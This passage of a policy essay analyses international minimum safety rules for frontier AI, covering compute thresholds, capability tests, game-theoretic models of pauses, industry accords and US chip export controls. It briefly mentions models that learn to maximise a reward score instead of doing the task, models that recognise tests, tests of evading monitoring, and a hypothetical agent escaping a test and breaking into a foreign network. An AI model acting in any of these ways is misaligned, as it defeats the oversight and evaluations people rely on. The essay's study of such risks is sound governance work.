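Members would wait nearly three years on average, during which the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 150-fold.

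A treaty's strength depends heavily on which compute threshold applies when its members can't agree on a new one. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the threshold but kept the old definition in force until the agency acted. A treaty with the same default would become weaker every year that its members disagreed. They could reverse the default by agreeing once to divide the threshold by six each year unless they voted to stop. A government that wanted to block cuts would then have to win a vote instead of just withholding its consent.

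An automatic schedule for lowering the threshold depends on a prediction of how fast efficiency will improve. Starting from 10^26, cutting the threshold sixfold each year would bring it to 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. If efficiency had improved only threefold a year, the right figure would be 3.7 × 10^24, and the treaty would cover many models that members never meant to regulate. If it had improved tenfold a year, the right figure would be 10^23, and the treaty would miss models it should cover. Members could correct the rate every year or two using new measurements, but they would need to agree on who takes them.

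A falling threshold brings in smaller developers even if its schedule is accurate. By the table's second year, a run at the threshold costs less than $2 million, which some university groups could afford. The Secure Chips Agreement's rising threshold would avoid this. But governments worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, need the threshold to fall, because the danger doesn't shrink when training gets cheaper. If they are worried mainly about new and poorly understood abilities, they can let it rise with the frontier. A floor that has to address both concerns could require a simple notification above a low threshold and impose expensive duties only above a higher one.

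Members could also let a technical body change the threshold. California's lawmakers considered a similar power in SB 53, which would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer as technology changed, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature had removed that power by September, another Assembly analysis shows. Governments may be even less willing to give such a power to foreign officials.

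Robert Trager, who led the earlier proposal to certify countries, has suggested a quicker way to create a standards body. His Foreign Affairs essay, summarised in the Bulgarian article *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, proposes setting one up by a summit declaration, after which governments would write its standards into their own laws. The G7 created the international body for money-laundering rules this way in 1989, and about 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. A new threshold would not need a new treaty, but each parliament could still delay or omit it.

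### Counting every stage of training

Some models look small because a law counts only part of their training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code and is rewarded when it succeeds. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that most frontier AI laws are based on the assumption that greater capability comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies have been turning to other methods.

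Kaplan's figures show how much training after pretraining can add to a model's capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A rule that counted only pretraining would have treated all three models the same.

California already counts later tuning and modification towards its 10^26 threshold, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. An international floor should do the same, or developers could stay under it by shifting computing from pretraining to later stages. But this would not have covered most of the 2026 Claude models, because Anthropic's figures already include later training, according to McCandlish, as reported by backslashN. Counting every stage also does not account for the effect of better algorithms.

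This remedy also makes inspection harder, because a model in reinforcement learning generates answers much as it does for customers. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need access to records of what the chips were doing, and governments may resist that more than a count of chips. Members would also have to agree on when a series of updates becomes a new model. But they would need to reopen these definitions only when training methods changed, so they would have to agree less often than if they set a new number every year.

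### Measuring what a model can do

Regulators could measure the model instead of the compute used to train it. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared limit on pretraining loss, the size of a model's errors when it predicts text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the limit would hold until laboratories could monitor and understand their models well enough. An advantage over a compute threshold is that developers can't evade a loss limit by finding a better pretraining method, which would only make them reach the limit sooner.

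But loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on Anthropic's index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The comparison comes from a competitor of OpenAI, and the tests used different settings, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for these caveats to explain easily. Companies also measure loss on different text, so governments would have to agree on a common, secret sample before comparing developers.

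Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If they reward the wrong behaviour, a model may learn to maximise its score instead of doing the task. The same concern applies to a compute threshold that ignores later training. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models have become better at recognising tests, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

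He would combine capability tests on finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measures of how far AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside companies. Developers would also wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. This mix fits the risk better than a single number, and a developer can't avoid it by training more efficiently. But most of these checks need a finished model, so members would still need another trigger for duties that apply during training.

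Capability tests may not be good enough. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned that they were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. A country could also run a weak version of a test and certify a model that would fail elsewhere. To prevent this, member countries would have to agree on the tasks, the tools the model may use and how much effort testers put into getting its best performance. Those details go out of date quickly, and developers can train models for a test that every government has approved in public. A standing body could replace the tests in secret, but member countries would then be accepting duties without having seen the tests that trigger them.

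### Regulating the company

A developer can reduce the compute used in one training run more easily than it can shrink the whole company. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal to regulate companies based on their total spending on AI development instead of the compute used for each model. Under this proposal, Anthropic would still be covered however little compute its next Claude model took, and so would any model it kept for its own staff.

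A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows what such a definition might include. It lists six measures of a company's scale:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
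- training above 10^26 FLOP, or another figure set by a state commission
- more than 500 employees working on AI

To be covered, a company would have to meet the size requirement and also control AI systems above a capability threshold that the commission would define (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). This would exclude a large retailer that spends heavily on ordinary AI software.

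Spending thresholds are less suitable for an international agreement. A dollar buys more research in a country with lower wages, and exchange rates change. Inflation lowers a fixed threshold in real terms, though an annual adjustment, as in SB 1047, would fix that. State laboratories and armed forces may not publish accounts. A company could also avoid the rules by dividing its research among affiliates in several countries, each below the threshold. To prevent this, members would need a common rule on ownership and the right to see foreign accounts.

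A high spending threshold also misses efficient developers. If 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, a company that spends $400 million a year on rented chips could buy nearly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is well above California's compute threshold, but the company would still fall below a $500 million spending threshold.

Members could avoid some of the accounting problems by counting a company's chips instead of its money. Chips are easier to compare across countries than budgets, and the same count could cover a state laboratory. McCandlish has argued that regulators should look beyond the size of single training runs, although computing remains essential to AI research. One related recommendation from California's expert panel is to make developers report how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic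 releases*.

A leading developer is unlikely to give up chips when training becomes cheaper, because it can use them to train a better model or serve more customers. A company-wide chip count would therefore keep the leaders under the minimum rules for longer than a compute threshold for each training run, and members would have fewer revisions to negotiate. It would not cover a small company that learned the leaders' methods two years later and needed only 900 chips. Members would still need a low compute threshold or a test of the finished model to cover that company.

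## Why would governments agree to a floor, and why might they refuse?

A government that agrees to a floor gives up the option of attracting AI developers with lighter rules. In return, other governments impose safety rules on developers it can't control. The value of that bargain depends on how dangerous the government thinks AI is, how much it expects to gain from leading in AI, and whether the other governments keep their word.

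### Two countries and a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that can each pause frontier AI development or carry on. A pause is stricter than most proposed floors, so the temptation to cheat is unusually strong. In Gan's example, each country values its own survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4. Carrying on costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one carries on and 40% if both do. If both pause, each can expect half the control, so each gets

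0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

A country that carries on alone takes all the control and gets

0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

The first column of figures shows what one country gets in Gan's example. The other two columns each change one assumption.

| What happens | Gan's example | One country racing is as dangerous as two | Even chance of catching a cheat in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
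| It carries on alone | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Both carry on | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| It pauses alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Gan's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if neither did.

The figures in the second column apply if a single country racing ahead creates the full 40% risk. Carrying on alone is then worth less than a joint pause, because the country that cheats would probably destroy what it hoped to win. This is an assurance game, in which each country pauses if it is sure the other will and carries on if it isn't.

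Inspection can have the same effect. The last column keeps Gan's original risks but gives inspectors a 50% chance of finding a secret programme in time for the other country to restart its own. Cheating is then worth 2.1, the average of 3.2 and 1.0, which is less than 2.5. A detection chance of 32% would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. If each country valued control at 10 instead of 4, the chance would have to be 54%. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest to win therefore needs much stricter inspection before it can rely on a rival with the same view.

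Neither change guarantees a pause, because in both assurance games a country that expects its rival to carry on should carry on too. The figures are also illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

With more than two countries, staying out can become more attractive as others join. In the earlier ten-country example, an outsider gained 3 when three others adopted the rule and 9 when nine did, because it shared the benefits without taking on the rule's burdens. A country that stays out of an AI floor could also attract developers. Suppose ten developers want to escape the floor and five equally attractive countries stay out. Each of the five can expect two developers, but if four of them then join, the remaining country can expect all ten.

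### How long a pause could hold

An agreement that works at first may later fail. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing capacity doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating late can therefore catch up faster. The follower begins six months behind and would at first need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six months.

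The leader then has less time to react, so inspectors have to look harder, which costs both countries more. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept inspection that costs it more than 1.5. The table gives each country's inspection cost in the same units, using Gan's assumed price.

| Length of pause so far | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection | Worth continuing? |
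|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18.9 months | 6.9 months | 1.50 | Only just |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

Halving the price of inspection would let the pause last almost 32 months, while doubling the price would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also committed to equal, verified safety research, the pause could last about 25 months at the original price. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper inspection than this example assumes, or some other safeguard.

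Gan counts only the money and staff that inspection requires, but governments may worry more about what inspectors would learn. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. But cheating on a floor that required only testing would gain less than cheating on a freeze on frontier development, so such a floor could probably tolerate slower or less thorough inspection.

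### Rivals that share a disaster

Fear of a shared disaster can restrain rivals even without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies can develop AI. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

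Let h summarise the risk from racing, and let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed. A company's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate b. There are three possible outcomes when the companies start level:

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), they can't sustain a safe pace.
- If h is between that figure and (1 − g)a, both racing and a safe pace are stable.
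- If h is above (1 − g)a, a safe pace is stable and unconditional racing isn't.

If a is 2, b is 1 and safety research moves at half of top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to 90% of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies now give up little growth by keeping to a safe pace. Public spending on safety research could therefore make AI safer and restraint easier to agree on.

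Fudenberg and Koh studied companies but think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the governments' beliefs about risk matter as much as the risk itself. A government that believes the risk h is below the lower cutoff would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In an extension of the model, each company's new AI systems stay hidden for a fixed period before release. If companies doing safety research advance at half of top speed and the delay is six months, one company could secretly build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. The companies race whatever the delay if the risk is low, and can keep to a safe pace whatever the delay if the risk is high enough. At risk levels in between, restraint may survive only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh conclude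 that companies can benefit from letting outside evaluators report on unreleased systems.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, recommends that the United States and China exchange the locations of major AI data centres and updates on their companies' internal models. Each could then judge how close the other was to developing a dangerous system, and the exchange would help prepare for formal inspections.

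### What a common rule could be worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much three competing laboratories would gain from a rule that bound them all. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable.

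| Who slows down | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All three, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One alone | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs between laboratories | 57% |

The last row matters most for a government or company thinking of acting alone. When one laboratory slows to 0.06%, its rivals slow only partly, and the reduction in risk is about 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three laboratories.

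The laboratories race because each weighs a month's delay differently from the group. For the group, waiting a month is worthwhile if it cuts the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 0.25%, which covers the cost of getting its profits later. A single laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it needs a cut three times as large. It also risks losing market leadership to the other two, which adds 7.5 points. It therefore waits only if the cut is at least

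3 × 0.25 + 7.5 = 8.25%,

or 33 times the group's figure.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 18-month period, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the laboratories chose to spend 50%. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead, the common rule would lower it to 3.8%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points. If it were below about 12%, the model would not produce the assumed race at any strength of competition. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5–10%, although Gan expects the risk during a full-speed race to be higher than a general estimate. The case for a common rule based on this model is therefore strongest for readers who already think the danger is large.

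### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), online participants played companies racing in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The winner received 100 units of experimental currency but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

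Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no safer than those facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants and found that the best predictor was the rival's last move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were 84–90% higher if the rival had just played unsafe.

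The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The experiment also can't show what caused a player's choice, because each move depended on the whole history of the race.

The result about rivals' moves fits an assurance game better than a simple race for advantage. People who respond to their rival's last move may return to safe play if the rival does. But the players risked only their own winnings, whereas a frontier AI disaster could also harm the rival and everyone else. They were also individuals playing for small sums, while a government has advisers, voters and more time to think.

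### The case for going first

A government can regulate without waiting for others. The AI Futures Project expects that a US halt would last about a year before China caught up, while a halt under an agreement would last years or decades. The project puts the current American lead at four to eight months, but catching up would take longer during a halt because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models and methods to copy.

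Gan turns this idea into a formula. If u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops, then at constant research speed

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

With a six-month lead and u of 3.9, the follower needs 12 months. That value of u would mean copying supplied about 80% of the follower's progress. Gan inferred this figure from the AI Futures Project's estimates because nobody has measured it. If copying supplied only half, u would be 1 and the leader would have about eight months.

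The AI Futures Project gives several reasons for the United States to slow down while it has a lead. China might slow down too, because it also wants AI to be safe. If China didn't, American regulators would still learn how to run a system that an agreement could later adopt, and the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. American companies could also use the pause to improve security. If a company moves fast with poor security, China might steal its best models soon after it finishes them.

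In Gan's model of two countries, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a joint pause of the same length. But a joint pause can last longer. After 24 months it lowers the risk to 7%, whereas a leader pausing alone for that long would have fallen behind.

However, those figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish can make the other's AI safe, perhaps by using its own AI for defence. If each country's programme stays dangerous until that country finishes, even a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%. The case for preserving a lead therefore depends partly on whether the leader could use it to make the other country's AI safe.

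### Anthropic's delay

A company can also act first. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland modelled the delay and found it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company can use what it learns when training begins.

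Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. In Lifland's projections, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay AI that can do all AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require an initial wait of 60–90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

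These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a floor on training alone could delay runs without slowing progress much. A floor meant to slow progress would also have to cover research, which would make it more intrusive and governments less likely to accept it.

Amodei believes that responsible companies can influence others without a treaty, because rivals copy practices that attract staff and customers. There is some evidence for this. After Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI promised to do the same, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But a company sacrifices far less by letting evaluators in than by giving up its lead, so the example is weak evidence that rivals would copy a real slowdown.

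### Objections to any floor

A leading government might refuse a floor mainly because its country might never get the chance to recover if it fell behind in AI. Whistleblowers, journalists and courts watch its companies, while a more closed state could cheat with less chance of exposure. Even honest compliance could slow it down. If an eight-week review delayed three generations of models one after another, the delays would total nearly six months, which is most of the estimated American lead. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

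*Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the premise, arguing that a lead gained by dropping safety rules won't last, because AI capabilities spread quickly between countries, and that a race without safeguards leaves both sides less secure. Lifland's estimate also suggests that a review shortens the lead by less time than the review takes, provided research continues. But a rule that barely slows the leader also gives safety researchers little extra time, so its benefits have to come from the tests and security measures it requires.

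Another worry is that large companies will use a floor to keep out competitors. Suppose the required tests cost $20 million, as they did for Tern. That is about a tenth of the cost of Tern's $200 million run, but nearly three times the cost of a $7 million run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A newcomer could avoid one country's rule by setting up elsewhere, but it couldn't avoid a common floor that way. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the proposed slowdown, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

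Gan's model of laboratories gives this objection some support. Its common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff and leaves out what customers gain or lose, so companies might favour a slowdown that was too long for everyone else. Imposing heavy duties only above a high threshold, or subsidising tests for small developers, would reduce the harm to competition. Governments would also have to set the limits themselves, because rivals that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law.

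A mistaken rule does more damage when every country adopts it. California can amend a bad threshold in one legislative session, but a treaty might need the consent of governments that benefit from the mistake. A fixed threshold can need amending quickly, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the one set at 10^26 FLOP. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, supports international action but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse" in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees.

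Different national rules can also catch different problems. Suppose three countries test the same model, and each country's method has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

If all three use the same method and it fails in the same way everywhere, the chance is still 50%. Variety also lets governments compare results and copy what works. A floor preserves some of this variety, because members can add their own tests, but it rules out experiments with lighter requirements. It would preserve more if it specified what tests must establish and let each country choose the method.

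Countries without a frontier developer have a different complaint. Under many of the proposed floors, the United States and China would settle the main terms, and the MIRI agreement would give only those two a veto. A country with cheap electricity might then have to pay for inspectors, enforce rules that others had written for their own companies, and give up a chance to attract data centres. It could reasonably ask for a vote and help with the costs. The minimum tax will not have reassured such governments, because the largest home country won an exemption after the others had changed their laws.

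Some of these objections apply to certain duties more than others. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024), Dennis and colleagues give four reasons for regulating something internationally:

- One country's activity can harm others.
- Companies can avoid a national rule by moving.
- Some governments lack the expertise or money to regulate well.
- Incompatible national rules make trade and cooperation harder.

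They find a strong case for international work on model evaluations, incident monitoring and the oversight of computing providers, and a weaker or mixed one for data privacy and bias. The case for protecting a model's parameters from theft would also be strong, because a thief can use them anywhere. The third reason partly addresses the complaint from smaller countries. A floor that came with shared testing would give them protection they couldn't afford alone, though they would still need a say in what the tests covered.

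### What Washington has said

Pressure for international action came partly from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for an immediate halt. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. The letter described every company and country as under pressure not to slow down alone, as players are in an assurance game when they doubt that the others will cooperate.

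Amodei went further in September, arguing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. In the two-country game, Trump was putting a very high value on control, which makes cheating more tempting and means an agreement would need stricter inspection.

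On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Each company agreed to four kinds of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
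- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called this approach self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

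The Accord has some of the content of a floor but none of the obligations between governments. It also lets each company develop as fast as it likes, so it would not slow the race in Gan's model. Even if audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Gan did not model how well the audits would work, so the Accord could do more good than this comparison suggests.

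### What Beijing has said

Chinese reactions to Amodei's September proposal were hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, as calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance. The newspaper does not set government policy, but its objection has some basis. Under the proposal, China would accept safety limits while still facing export controls, and a Chinese official could see that as a request to stay behind in AI.

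China has not rejected international rules in general. Its top diplomat said in 2026 that Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, which cites CNBC. Helping to design the organisation would address China's complaint about being excluded, but the United States might then suspect that the rules favoured China.

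The two governments have at least agreed on the incident-reporting hotline, which the White House announced while hosting a Chinese state visit. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards further cooperation. If an AI agent escaped a test and broke into a foreign network, the hotline could stop the other side from mistaking the accident for an attack. But a hotline works only when a government chooses to use it, so it would not reveal a secret training run. Each country would need to be able to detect the other's secret runs before it could safely hold back its own training.

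## How could members deal with countries that stay outside?

A country that stays outside weakens the common rules only if companies can profitably train models there. Members can prevent that by keeping advanced chips out of the country, refusing to buy models trained there, or making their own companies and cloud providers follow the rules wherever they operate.

How strong members' measures need to be depends on what the floor requires. If it requires tests that cost Tern $420 million, and moving to a holdout costs $300 million, Tern gains $120 million by moving. If it bans a run that would have earned Tern $2 billion, Tern gains $1.7 billion by moving. The table shows how strong each measure would have to be to cancel the gain on its own. The first row assumes that renting chips for the run costs $200 million in a member country.

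| Measure | Floor that requires tests | Cap that bans the run |
|---|---|---|
| Denying advanced chips | The chips Tern can still get do less than about 63% as much work per dollar | Less than about 11% |
| Refusing the model | Members' customers provide at least 6% of Tern's earnings from it | At least 85% |
| Binding the company | Getting out of the rule, for example by changing its legal seat, costs Tern at least $120 million more | At least $1.7 billion more |

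Fairly weak measures could therefore protect a testing requirement, while a cap would need a near-total chip embargo or the support of almost every large market.

### A chip rule that follows the customer

The United States already sets conditions that apply to chips after they leave the country. Its newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, responds to Chinese developers' use of leased Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the gap in the rules to 2023, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred shipments to other countries "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention renting out computing power.

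Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies more than 12 million units of computing power. BIS calculates this by adding up the chips' ratings for "total processing performance". The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

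That limit is low. Running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform

750 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a quarter of the EU's threshold. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 chips in Malaysia is at least 48 times the limit.

Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the operator can't or won't tell them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the restricted use. Separate sites that work as a single pool count as one. The rule also covers indirect use, such as a data centre in Singapore that serves a local company training a model for a Chinese one.

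For anyone designing a floor, the rule's most useful feature is that it covers chips already in place. BIS treats a change of use as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same building with the same owner. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), operators that already supply a "significant" amount of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. BIS has not defined "significant" and will decide each application case by case.

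The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports monthly. Such requirements now cover about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chip factories also need a licence to ship certain advanced chips to any country if BIS has not approved or authorised their designer. This makes it harder for a restricted country to design its own chips and have them made abroad.

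These restrictions depend on the customer's nationality, not on how carefully it trains its models or how strict its government is. An American developer that tested nothing would not need its data centre to have a licence, but a Chinese developer would, even if it tested every model thoroughly and China had the world's strictest AI law. The rule shows that conditions on chips can still apply after the chips are exported, but no international minimum safety rules yet use such conditions.

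Under a safety version, suppliers could check whether the customer's country had signed up to the common minimum rules, or whether a member's regulator had approved the training run. Much of the paperwork could stay the same, but a supplier can find out where a company is headquartered far more easily than whether a training run met a testing standard.

The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS maintains that some leases were illegal all along, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half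 of a data centre's computing capacity.

### What control over chips depends on

Denying chips to countries that stay outside works because so few companies can make advanced ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips below 14 nanometres, a measure of how finely a factory can print circuits.

The United States claims authority over many chips made in foreign factories, and its controls on a chip still apply after a foreign company builds the chip into a server. But the United States still relies on its allies. Mondaq (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would impose American controls on chipmaking equipment in allied countries that did not adopt matching controls. The bill suggests that allies do not always agree to do so.

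Host countries' cooperation matters too, because American officials can't inspect data centres in Singapore at will. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, promised action against companies that use Singapore to get around them. He also offered to help American officials carry out inspections there, as they had done at one data centre company in June 2025. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply with the new rule.

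Both governments want American chips and have reason to fear penalties. The Commerce Department has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions. The two governments might cooperate less if they could buy enough chips elsewhere.

China is the most likely alternative supplier of chips, and Huawei has already bid to build AI data centres in Egypt. In the worked example, it would be worthwhile for Tern to escape a testing floor even if Chinese chips did only 63% as much work per dollar as Nvidia's, provided it could get enough of them. However, Chinese developers were still rushing to reserve Nvidia chips abroad in November 2026, which suggests that China does not yet make enough good chips for its own companies. A holdout might therefore have to wait some years for large exports.

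American policy could shorten that wait. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump has also suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips there in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Other members could not enforce the minimum rules by denying chips to holdouts if the main supplier sold to those countries for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

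Better algorithms also make chip denial harder, because members have to stop smaller shipments each year.

### Refusing the model

Members can restrict access to their markets in two ways. They can admit only models that meet the minimum rules, wherever they were trained, as the EU's AI Act does. This gives a developer in a non-member country a reason to comply even if its government never joins. Or members can refuse every model from a non-member country, which puts more pressure on the government but also punishes careful developers there.

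The first approach suits a testing floor. Members would need to provide only 6% of Tern's earnings, so a few large markets could make Tern comply without help from other countries. Under a cap, Tern would leave unless members provided 85% of its earnings. Reaching that share would probably require the United States to join, and no group of smaller countries could replace it.

Closing members' markets does little about models that aren't sold there, and regulators would also lack evidence to judge those that are. They can test a finished model, but its parameters don't show where the developer trained it or whether anyone protected them from theft. Regulators need the developer's records to find out, and a country outside the agreement has no duty to let inspectors check them. Members could make the seller responsible for providing this evidence, as the US chip rule does with customer information,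 and refuse any model that comes without records they can verify.

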